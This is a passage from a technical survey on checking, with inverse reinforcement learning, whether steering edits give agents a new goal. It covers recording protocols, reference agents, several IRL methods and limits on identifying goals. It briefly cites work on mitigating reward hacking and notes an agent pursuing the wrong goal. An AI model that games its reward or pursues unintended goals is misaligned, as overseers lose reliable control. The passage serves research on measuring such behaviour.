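IRL assumes that the whole record comes from one agent, so the edit must stay the same throughout. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that edits to robot policies usually keep a constant strength during a run, and proposes a method that adjusts the strength as the robot moves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists edits to language models that also vary. Some switch on only for certain prompts, and others get stronger or weaker depending on the model's current activations.

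Such edits are not a problem if their strength depends only on the current state, because the edited agent then still has one set of action probabilities for each state. If the strength depends on what happened earlier, the agent may act differently in the same state. In the Sokoban experiment, for example, the direction vector disappears once the agent has stepped onto the long route. Adding the missing information to the state fixes this, and here that means recording whether the agent has already taken that step.

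Researchers can also cause this problem by changing the edit's strength between recordings or combining runs with different target squares. Suppose an agent steps ahead to B 90% of the time with the edit and 10% of the time without it. If the edit was active in half the runs, the agent steps ahead 50% of the time in the combined record. IRL might then infer that the agent values A and B about equally, which is false both with and without the edit.

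### Recording probabilities as well as actions

If the agent's network outputs action probabilities, these give much more information than actions sampled from them. Estimating a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value from samples would take about 9,900 visits to the same state, while the network gives the exact number in a single computation. Without the probabilities, IRL's reward estimates for rare actions are unreliable.

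Recording the sampled actions is still necessary because the software that runs the agent may not follow the probabilities. If it always chooses the most probable action, an agent with probabilities of 60% and 40% takes the first action every time, and the probabilities alone would misdescribe the policy that was run. The sampled actions and the states that followed them also provide the data for estimating the dynamics.

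Some policies have no list of probabilities to save. Motus, for example, produces continuous commands from random noise. Changing only the noise altered its first commands by 0.220 radians, while changing the instruction altered them by 0.096. For a policy like this, researchers should save the random seed, use the same seeds for every agent and take several samples in each state. Otherwise the noise may hide the effect of an edit or be mistaken for one.

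### Choosing starting states

An agent that always starts in the same place visits only a small part of its environment, so its behaviour gives little evidence about the rewards elsewhere. The record should therefore include runs from starting positions that the agent would rarely reach by itself. In the maze experiment, recording only on the top-right path would have missed the region where the edit usually failed.

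Mini and colleagues could calculate their agent's action probabilities at every open square by placing it there, because its network responds only to the current image. The actions of an agent with memory can also depend on earlier steps. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its end. Their agent solved none of these levels when it had to act at once, but it solved the vast majority when it was made to wait a few steps first, which gave it time to complete its plan. IRL applied only to its immediate moves could produce a reward function that places no value on the second box, so such an agent is worth recording both with and without a waiting period.

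### Varying layouts and dynamics

If every recording uses the same layout, a habit can look like a goal. Li and colleagues replayed 1,000 starting states with ten robot policies, each time asking for a different object. The policies moved the requested object every time in only 3.9% of the states, and in 68% they moved the same object whatever the instruction. In ordinary tests, this habit produced a high score when the requested object was the one the policies tended to choose anyway. Success was 77.0% in a scene where that object, the smaller block, was requested, and 1.2% in one where the requested object was the block on a plate.

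For an edited agent, the equivalent is to swap the positions of A and B, close the usual corridor and move the starting point. Researchers also need to know that the agent can cope with the new layout. Li and colleagues tested the policies on the original tasks behind their scenes and found that nine of the ten policies could do at least nine of the ten tasks, so a lack of skill was unlikely to explain the wrong choices. Without such a check, IRL may assign a low reward to a goal that the agent lacks the skill to reach.

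Researchers should also change the dynamics where they can, for example by making a corridor one-way. Otherwise IRL may assign reward to a move instead of the place it leads to, as with the log-policy reward. The agent must be able to detect the change, which should ideally be of a kind it met in training. If the floor becomes slippery but looks the same, the agent will probably keep its old route, and researchers will learn nothing about its goal.

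### Choosing the reference agents

A small experiment by Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, shows why an edited agent needs several points of comparison. Their agent could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route, and they wanted it to prefer the upper one. They compared the share of runs by that route:

- Unedited agent: 43%
- Random edit: 45%
- Three existing steering methods: 41%, 45% and 49%
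- Their own edit, calculated from the effect of each action on the new reward: 82%
- Agent with further training on the new reward: 86%

The existing methods all derive their edits from activations recorded along the two routes. At the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever route it is about to take, so the activations for the two routes differ only after the choice. An edit built from these differences may therefore represent being on the upper route without making the agent choose it.

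Without a record of the unedited agent's behaviour, researchers might credit the edit with moves that the old goal also requires. The unedited agent may not have a single clear goal. In mazes where Mini and colleagues' unedited agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Its choice depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

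The retrained agent shows how close ordinary training on the target reward comes to producing the intended behaviour. Without this comparison, researchers might blame the edit for errors caused by the task's difficulty or the IRL method. Poupart and colleagues trained their agent for only three more updates, so longer training might have set a higher standard.

Retraining can also produce the wrong goal. An agent retrained with B in one place could learn to go to that place, as the maze agent did with the corner, so B should appear in many positions. Even varying B's position may not be enough. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares, and it was still less likely to reach cheese further from the corner.

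Retraining can start from the unedited agent or from scratch. An agent that continues from its old training may still partly pursue the old goal, as Brown and Young found, so training from scratch gives a cleaner reference. Training from scratch may also produce an agent with different skills or more random behaviour. Retraining several agents with different random seeds would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

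A fourth agent with a random edit of the same size is worth adding. In Sokoban, this was the only way to learn that almost any disturbance might make the agent take the long route. When an input sets the goal, researchers can easily get another reference for comparison by changing the input and leaving the network alone. Moving the real cheese and changing the robot's instruction both provided such a reference.

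All the agents should face the same states. If each agent supplies only its own runs, the unedited agent's record will mostly cover the way to A and the edited agent's the way to B. Their recovered rewards could then differ only because each is well determined in a different part of the maze. The choice of transitions also affects the distance. One solution is to pool the states the agents visited and obtain every agent's action probabilities in each of them.

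### Splitting the record

If an edit works only in part of an environment or for part of a run, the agent may have no single objective. Averaging over the whole behaviour record can hide this, so researchers should compare parts of the record before inferring a reward.

To test for an effect of time, researchers can compare the agent's action probabilities in the same state early and late in a run, or before and after the edit's strength changes. A network without memory gives identical probabilities if the edit is constant. A difference means the agent is responding to something missing from the recorded state.

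An effect of position is harder to detect, because an agent with a single goal also acts differently in different places. For example, it may prefer A to B only because B is further away. The comparison therefore needs matched choices, such as two junctions in different parts of the maze that are each one step from A and two steps from B.

Suppose a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 2 steps towards B 91.5% of the time and towards A 7.5% of the time at the first junction. The difference in value between the two moves is

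2 × log(0.915 / 0.075) ≈ 5

in favour of B. If the agent chooses the two moves equally often at the second junction, the difference there is 2 × log(1) = 0. A reward that depends only on whether the agent reaches A, B or C cannot explain both results, although a reward for individual moves could.

Small differences between the parts may be due to chance. Steps from the same run are not independent, so treating each step as a separate observation makes the results look more certain than they are. Li and colleagues avoided this by resampling starting configurations, keeping all the trials from each one together.

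If a clear difference remains, researchers can infer a separate reward for each part of the record, or add the relevant variable to the state and infer one reward that depends on it. The second option gives the reward more freedom to fit the data, so researchers need to test its predictions on choices left out of the fit. Without the split, IRL would return a single reward, and its distance from the target could be moderate even if the agent pursued B faithfully in half the maze and ignored it in the other half.

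## Inferring a reward from the recorded behaviour

An inference method uses the recorded behaviour to estimate a reward, or a range of likely rewards. The simplest method calculates the reward directly from the agent's action probabilities. Maximum-entropy IRL fits weights for features that the researchers choose, and adversarial IRL uses a simulator to train a neural network as the reward. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, and the methods differ in which of them they return and in the resources they need.

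### Reading the reward from action probabilities

If the network outputs action probabilities, the log-policy reward is the temperature times their logarithms, and computing it takes one run of the network per state. If researchers have only the sampled actions, they first train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, then use the classifier's probabilities.

The log-policy reward is enough for STARC, but for predictions about a changed maze, or a distance that covers other dynamics, researchers need to restrict the reward's form. In the junction world with a one-way corridor, they could allow rewards only for entering A, B and C. With a temperature of 2, the log-policy rewards for stepping ahead, left and right were −0.18, −5.18 and −9.18, so the restricted reward must satisfy

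0.9R(B) − R(A) = 5 and R(A) − R(C) = 4

Setting R(C) to 0 gives 4 for A and 10 for B, which is the target reward. Any other choice for C adds the same amount to all three returns. The fit should cover records from several layouts, because records from one maze cannot rule out a habit of stepping ahead.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a more general procedure, GenPQR. Researchers choose a reference policy μ and declare its average reward g(s) in each state, much as economists declare the reward of an anchor action. The procedure then has three steps:

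1. Obtain u(s, a) = λ log π(a|s), from the network or a classifier.
2. Find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′|s′)Q(s′, a′)]. One way is to start with Q = 0, compute the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fit a new Q to the results by regression, and repeat.
3. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s)Q(s, a′) + g(s).

Suppose the reference policy steps right at the junction, with a declared reward of 0, and takes the only move in the corridor, with a declared reward of 10. Q in the corridor is then 0 − 10 = −10. At the junction, Q is −0.18 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.18 for stepping ahead, −5.18 for stepping left and −9.18 for stepping right. Subtracting the reference value of −9.18 gives rewards of 0, 4 and 0, so the procedure again recovers the target reward.

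It does so because the declared 10 was correct. For an agent that values A at 4 and B at 0, the same declaration would produce a reward of 10 for entering B and −9 for stepping into the corridor. That reward orders policies correctly in this maze, but it looks like the reward of an agent that wants B and dislikes corridors. Researchers testing an edit should therefore not take the declared values from the target reward.

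In simulations, GenPQR outperformed DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single anchor action, by the most when data on that action were scarce. With 200 runs and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 runs and a common anchor action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. When the researchers raised the number of actions to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

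The guarantees hold for a soft-optimal agent, and they weaken when the agent is nearly deterministic. One term in the error bound grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability. If that probability is 0.01% instead of 1%, the term is ten times larger, and offsetting the increase takes 100 times as much data. Reading exact probabilities from the network removes the term. If the probabilities are estimated, researchers can set a minimum value for them, and should use the same minimum for every agent they compare.

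An estimate from samples also needs a margin of error, but the biases of flexible machine-learning estimates make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction for quantities that vary smoothly with the policy and the dynamics, such as the difference in expected return between two fixed policies. The resulting intervals are valid in large samples, and quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves their width. The theory requires independent runs, a finite set of actions, a known discount factor, a soft-optimal agent, action probabilities that all stay above some positive minimum, and sufficiently accurate initial estimates.

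Researchers could use these intervals to check whether an edited agent's apparent preference for B over A is more than sampling noise. Van der Laan and colleagues don't work out a formula for distances between rewards. A simpler way to get a rough interval for a distance is to resample whole runs and repeat the inference, although this lacks the same guarantee.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Researchers who have only recorded runs but know the dynamics can fit a reward directly. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe each state by a list of features and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them. A path ζ with total feature counts f(ζ) then has the reward θ·f(ζ), where θ is the list of weights.

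Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the record. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond those the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, this is

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. For m recorded runs, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

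L(θ) = (1/m) Σ log P(ζᵢ|θ)

∇L(θ) = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observed counts are averaged over the record, and the expected counts over the paths that the current weights predict. If the agent reaches B more often than the weights predict, the weight on B goes up.

As an example of an update, suppose the edited agent reached B in 80 of 100 runs, A in 15 and C in 5. The junction world has three paths, and the features record which place the agent enters. With all weights at 0, the model assigns each place a probability of one third.

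| Place | Observed | Expected | Gradient | Weight after a step of size 1 | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | 0.333 | +0.467 | 0.467 | 0.501 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.333 | −0.183 | −0.183 | 0.262 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.333 | −0.283 | −0.283 | 0.237 |

The average log-likelihood rises from −1.10 to −0.83. Repeating the update brings it to its maximum of −0.61, where the predictions match the record. The weight on B then exceeds the weight on A by log(0.80/0.15) ≈ 1.67. This version doesn't discount, so if the target reward used γ = 0.9, an arrival at B would have to count as 0.9.

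A larger world has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the ends of runs, adding up the exponentiated rewards of every path that can follow each action. These sums give the action probabilities. A forward pass then uses the probabilities to calculate how often the agent is expected to visit each state, which gives the expected counts. Every update repeats both passes.

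They applied the method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance driven. The fastest route matched 72.4%, and the route predicted by a Boltzmann-rational model matched 77.3%. The gain over the Boltzmann-rational model was small but statistically significant.

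The two models differ most where routes branch unevenly. Suppose one turning leads to one route, another leads to two, and all three routes are equally good. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each turning half, so the two routes that share a turning get a quarter each. The same behaviour can therefore lead to different inferred rewards under the two models.

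Random outcomes cause a more serious problem. The 2008 method handles them approximately, by averaging exponentiated rewards over outcomes, which overvalues gambles. If an action leads to a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, its expected reward is 5, but the approximation gives log(0.5e¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 9.3. The later causal version is the better choice on a slippery floor because it averages the value of the next state before exponentiating, as the soft Bellman identity does.

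Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a form of the causal version that looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to the highest possible total of reward and entropy. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a false optimum. Fitting the same rewards by maximum likelihood can be non-convex when outcomes are random.

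They also prove that the method needs fewer runs than earlier guarantees implied. With n runs, the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of runs exceeds its lowest achievable value by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where earlier guarantees gave 1/√n. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, but this measure counts each combination of weights only as far as it affects behaviour, so more runs won't determine a weight that has no effect on what the agent does.

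These results hold even if the record doesn't cover every state or the agent doesn't fit the model exactly. If no weights reproduce the agent's behaviour, the estimate approaches the weights that fit best, so an estimate can be precise even when the model is poor. Including features for the old goal, the new goal and individual moves at least gives each plausible explanation its own weight. If a feature never appears in the record, as can happen with entering C in a small sample, its weight can go towards minus infinity unless the fit penalises large weights.

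### Adversarial IRL

Computing expected counts exactly is impractical for agents with large state spaces or continuous actions. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) develops adversarial IRL for such problems. The method replaces the exact calculation with a new policy that learns to imitate the recorded agent. It needs recorded runs and a simulator, but no explicit model of the dynamics.

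A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a transition came from the record and not from the new policy:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)]

Here π is the new policy and f is a learned function. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the new policy in the simulator.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the recorded transitions from the new ones.
3. Train the policy briefly on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.

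Suppose the recorded agent steps ahead 80% of the time and the new policy does so 20% of the time. With f = log 0.8, D is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and the policy receives a reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39 for stepping ahead, so it steps ahead more often. When it reaches 80%, D is 0.5, the reward is 0 and the two agents are indistinguishable. f is still log 0.8, so an unrestricted f is just the log-policy reward, obtained with far more computation.

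To recover something more useful, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The log-policy has this form, with the reward as g and the value function as h, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. An action affects f only through the state it leads to. Because g depends only on the current state, h has to account for the value of moving to a better one. This is meant to put all the shaping in h, leaving g as the true reward plus a constant.

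Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The states are suitably connected here if chains of these links join them all. The one-way junction world fails this requirement because the corridor leads only to B, so nothing links B to the other places. Letting the agent stand still, as the maze agent can, would add the missing link.

In small random environments that met the conditions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. After the researchers changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was still optimal, while one trained on a reward that could depend on actions did only slightly better than random. In a harder test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59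 for the original imitation policy.

Restricting the reward to states can also discard part of what an agent pursues. In a simulated running task where the dynamics did not change, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. If an edited agent has acquired a habit of making certain moves, a state-only reward would miss the habit or misattribute it to a preference for certain states.

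### The PointMaze warning

Gleave and colleagues used adversarial IRL in PointMaze, a task where a simulated point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The policies trained jointly with the reward had returns of about −5. New policies trained on the inferred reward had returns of about −27 for the state-only version and about −31 for the other version.

The inferred rewards were also far from the true one, at a distance of 572 for the state-only version and 776 for the other. On this scale, equivalent rewards are 0 apart, uncorrelated ones about 707 and opposite ones 1,000, so the second reward was further from the true one than an uncorrelated reward would be. A method that learned from reward labels, instead of from behaviour alone, came within 36 of the true reward, and one that learned from comparisons between runs came within 69.

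Even a perfect log-policy reward could score badly on this scale, but a new policy trained on it in the original maze should do well. The failure in the original maze suggests that the adversarial training never reached the equilibrium that the theory requires. Gleave and colleagues also found adversarial training slower and less stable than the alternatives. These results are from one simple task in 2020, and later implementations may do better.

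Before measuring any distance, researchers using adversarial IRL should check the recovered reward for gross faults by training a fresh policy on it in the original environment. It is safer to keep the method's policy and discard its reward. The GenPQR simulations, for example, took the policy from adversarial IRL and calculated a new reward from its action probabilities.

### Returning a spread of rewards

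A single recovered reward gives a single distance, even when the record supports many different rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the record D, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

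The likelihood P(D|R) comes from the behavioural model, commonly the Boltzmann-rational one.

Suppose the edited agent steps ahead in eight runs and left in two. The target reward gives 4 for A, and an alternative gives 7 for A but is otherwise the same. At a temperature of 2, an agent would step ahead with probability 91.5% and left with probability 7.5% under the target reward, compared with 72.5% and 26.7% under the alternative. The recorded runs are therefore about twice as likely under the alternative. If both rewards were equally plausible at first, the alternative now has a probability of 66%. With 100 runs in the same proportions, it would be nearly 900 times as likely as the target.

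When there are more than a few candidate rewards, researchers sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward, accepts or rejects it by a rule based on the posterior probabilities, and repeats. In the long run, it visits each reward in proportion to its probability. This is slow because the algorithm normally has to solve for the best policy under each proposed reward before it can calculate the likelihood, and it may have to do this thousands of times.

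*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a method that proposes action values and computes the reward that would produce them, rather than the reverse. This computation takes one step of the Bellman equation. ValueWalk scaled better than the original sampling method on small discrete problems, and it can handle continuous states.

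Faster approximations may not estimate uncertainty reliably. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a variational method, which fits a distribution of a fixed form, gave uncertainty estimates that were unreliable for choosing what to observe next. The experiments instead used sampling, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples, usually thinned to 50.

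To report a distance with its spread, researchers measure the distance from each sampled reward to the target. They might report a median of 0.3, with 90% of the samples between 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the rewards before measuring the distance can mislead, since errors in opposite directions cancel and the average may lie closer to the target than most of the samples do. The average is still good for choosing a policy. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir with showing that it minimises the expected loss.

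More data won't remove all of the spread, because the posterior matches the prior where behaviour does not constrain the reward. A prior centred on the target reward would make every agent look closer to the target, especially agents with the least informative records.

### Rewards written as code

The reward from adversarial IRL is a neural network, which researchers cannot easily read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions as Python programs. The language model proposes an initial set of programs from a few recorded runs. Adversarial IRL's loss is then used to score how well each program separates states in the record from states in other runs. The language model revises the better programs using examples of states they scored badly, and the search repeats. In some tasks, GRACE also trains a policy on the best program and adds that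 policy's runs as new counterexamples.

In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions, GRACE used eight recorded runs per task, while GAIL, a standard imitation method, used 2,000. On one task that requires opening two doors, policies trained on GRACE's reward always succeeded, compared with 37% of the time for GAIL. Across a set of tasks with one shared reward, the success rates were 92% for GRACE, 31% for GAIL and 95% for training on the true reward. On a new task with matching doors, GRACE reached only 35%, compared with 79% for the true reward.

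Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE has difficulty when a state is a long list of numbers. Its rewards led to scores of 5,809 and 5,921 with a simulated humanoid, depending on the language model, while adversarial IRL with 200 runs reached 6,512. Recovering a reward took about 2,000 language-model calls for each simulated robot task.

Readable code is useful for testing an edit because it can show directly whether the reward depends on place B or on the end of a corridor. It can also score transitions that are missing from the record. The language model's prior assumptions about what tasks are for probably help it learn from eight runs, but they may also lead it to write a reward for reaching the cheese in a maze on very little evidence. Using neutral labels for the objects would reduce this risk, as would testing each program on choices that the search did not use.

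In the BabyAI experiments, GRACE counted only the last state of each recorded run as a positive example. This suits an expert that always finishes its task. An edited agent that sometimes ends at the old goal would need a different rule, because the inferred reward program might otherwise reward both endings without showing how much the agent prefers one over the other.

### Which route suits which agent

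| Agent and record | Suitable route | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network with readable action probabilities | Log-policy reward, with a restricted form or declared values if the dynamics may change | Temperature and discount factor; the dynamics or recorded transitions for the second step |
| Sampled runs in a small, known world | Maximum-entropy IRL, in its causal version if outcomes are random | The dynamics and a good list of features |
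| Few runs, with uncertainty as the main concern | Bayesian IRL | The same, plus a prior and more computing time |
| Continuous actions or a very large state space | Adversarial IRL for the policy, then GenPQR for the reward | A simulator and a check with a fresh policy |
| States that a short program can describe | GRACE | A language model and choices left out of the search |

The maze and Sokoban agents belong in the first row because their networks choose from a short list of actions. All these methods can infer the wrong reward if the agent doesn't follow the assumed behavioural model.

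Researchers should use the same method to infer the edited and retrained agents' rewards, because each method has its own errors and its own way of choosing among the rewards that fit. If they used adversarial IRL for the edited agent and the log-policy for the retrained one, a gap of 0.3 between the agents' distances from the target reward might come entirely from the methods. The features, declared values, prior, discount factor and number of runs should also be the same for both agents and for the unedited agent.

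Using the same inference method on the edited and retrained agents doesn't guarantee equal errors. The retrained agent may be more deterministic, which makes its rare actions harder to estimate from samples. To measure these errors, researchers can simulate a soft-optimal agent for the target reward, with the same temperature and number of runs as each real agent, and infer its reward in the same way. If the simulated agent's recovered reward lies 0.2 from the target, a distance of 0.25 for the edited agent is little evidence that its goal is wrong.

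## When the edited agent does not act like a goal-seeker

IRL returns a reward whether or not the agent has a goal. Any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, because the log of the policy is itself such a reward. Skalse and Abate point out that every such policy is also Boltzmann-rational for some reward. So a perfect fit is no evidence that the edited agent is pursuing a goal.

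Suppose a building has two rooms, each laid out like the junction world with a one-way corridor. In the first room, the edited agent steps ahead, left and right with probabilities of 91.5%, 7.5% and 1.0%, like an agent that wants B. In the second, it chooses each move a third of the time. At a temperature of 2, the log-policy reward fits the behaviour in both rooms exactly, with values of −0.18, −5.18 and −9.18 for the three moves in the first room and −2.20 for every move in the second.

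Taken literally, it describes an agent that wants B in one room and doesn't care where it goes in the other. But the edit may have left the agent wanting B in both rooms but unable to find B in the second. Or the agent may have no goal in either room, only a habit of stepping ahead in the first.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent.

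For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. If an agent always heads for B, all of these pairs explain its behaviour:

- The agent wants B and plans well.
- The agent wants to avoid B and plans as badly as possible.
- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for each move the agent makes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.

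Observing the agent in more environments can't rule any of these out, because each pair can match what the agent would do in every environment.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show in three steps why this fails:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
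2. The last two pairs in the list need only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so they are close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so wanting B and planning well is about as simple as avoiding B and planning badly.

They also argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify every human bias. This is a conjecture, and it is weaker for a maze agent, which may be just a slightly noisy B-seeker. But a short description of the agent's goal and planning is also a short description of its policy, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the true one, and we still can't use simplicity to choose between them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

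In one of their examples, which closely resembles an edit, someone overrides a person's behaviour, for instance with drugs or brain surgery. The person may still plan well but have a new goal while overridden, or may have the same goal but be unable to act on it. Both explanations fit everything the person does, with and without the override. Similarly, "the edit made the agent want B" and "the agent still wants A, but the edit forces its moves" fit the same records.

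### Evidence from outside the record

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs assumptions that can't come from observation. A behavioural model is one such assumption. For example, assuming that the agent is soft-optimal rules out the avoid-B explanation.

Researchers can better justify this assumption for an artificial agent than for a person, because they can train similar agents on rewards they have chosen and measure how far the resulting policies depart from the model. But they must still assume that the edit left the agent's planning intact, which is doubtful if the edit pushes activations far outside their normal range, as the steering vectors in Shih and colleagues' experiments did.

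The network's internals can also help identify the agent's goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from how confidently Bob is playing and calls if it is *below* 50%, because this Alice wants to lose to Bob. Both programs call in this hand, but reading the one Alice runs would show which goal she has, if the variables mean what their names suggest.

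Probes have the same weakness, because a researcher chooses their labels, but they can still be informative. In the Sokoban experiment, the probes detected a plan for the whole long route after the edit, which is evidence that the edit did not just force one move at a time.

A third source of evidence is the agent's training history. Training adjusted the unedited agent's weights to increase its return under a known reward, so the agent is very unlikely to have the opposite goal and choose the actions that serve it worst. Its exact goal is less certain. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. For the edited agent, the training history is mainly evidence about its goal and planning before the edit. Training did not select the edit for making the agent pursue B in unfamiliar situations.

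### Which modelling errors IRL tolerates

Even an agent with a clear goal won't follow the assumed behavioural model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much this matters. Let f be the assumed model and g the agent's true way of turning a reward into a policy. If the agent's reward is R*, researchers observe g(R*) and look for a reward R with f(R) = g(R*). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

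1. f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, so the recovered reward is always within ε of the true one;
2. f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, so the inference would also work if f were correct;
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce;
4. f and g are different.

Here d is a STARC distance, which is 0 if two rewards order all policies identically and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. A reward that makes all policies equally good is at distance 0.5 from every reward that ranks some policies above others.

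In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked instead whether the recovered reward gives exactly the right optimal policies, or exactly the right ordering of all policies. The table combines both sets of results. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, agents are soft-optimal.

| Assumed model | Wrong temperature | Other errors about how the agent chooses | Wrong discount factor or dynamics |
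|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Has no temperature | Not robust to any | No guarantee below a distance of 0.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | Order of all policies still correct | Best policies still correct if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| Maximum causal entropy | Order of all policies still correct | No simple rule known | No guarantee below 0.5 |

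A wrong temperature is harmless because it only multiplies the recovered reward by a constant. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates random errors less well. Suppose an agent takes the best action, going to B, 90% of the time and otherwise goes to A or C at random. Fitting the model correctly gives B the highest reward, but it also gives A and C equal rewards, since the agent goes to each 5% of the time.

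For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate also give an exact limit for distances below 0.5. The error stays within ε if and only if the agent acts as the model would predict for a slightly altered reward. The alteration can be at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times the size of the canonicalised reward, not counting changes that preserve the order of policies. When ε is 0.1, the limit is about 20%.

The result for the discount factor is surprising because it holds however small the mistake is. Suppose the agent in the junction world has the target reward and a discount factor of 0.9, but researchers assume 0.89. They might recover a reward of 543 for stepping into the corridor, −600 for entering B, 4 for A and 0 for C. Under their assumption, going to B returns 543 − 0.89 × 600 = 9, so the fit is perfect. With the correct discount factor, going to B returns only 543 − 0.9 × 600 = 3, so the recovered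 reward wrongly ranks A above B.

Mistakes about the dynamics can cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where each move may slide the agent diagonally. Two different rewards both average 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left on this grid, so they predict identical behaviour. Without slipping, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. A researcher who overlooks the slipping could confuse the two.

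These are worst cases, and a single bad pair of rewards breaks the guarantee. A reward of 543 followed by −600 would be a strange result for an inference method. If researchers allow rewards only for entering A, B and C, the same mistake gives a reward of 9 / 0.89 ≈ 10.1 for B, close to the correct 10. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They also cite an experimental study in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the behavioural model improved.

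### Why near-random behaviour is a special danger

Another theorem, which is harder to dismiss, concerns small errors in the observed policy. Skalse and Abate prove that in any behavioural model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, as it does in both noisy models, two policies can be arbitrarily close even though the rewards behind them are almost 1 apart.

A very weak preference for B and a very weak preference against it both produce nearly random behaviour. A STARC distance ignores the strength of preferences, so it treats these two rewards as opposites.

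In the second room, the agent moves at random. Suppose that in 100 recorded choices it happens to step ahead 36 times, left 33 times and right 31 times. Compared with going to C, the estimated value of going to B is

2 × log(36/31) ≈ 0.30

and that of going to A is 2 × log(33/31) ≈ 0.13. The values under the target reward are 9 and 4, about 30 times as large and in nearly the same proportion. After rescaling, the distance from the target would be close to 0, although the agent has no preference at all. With the counts for B and C reversed, the distance would be close to 1.

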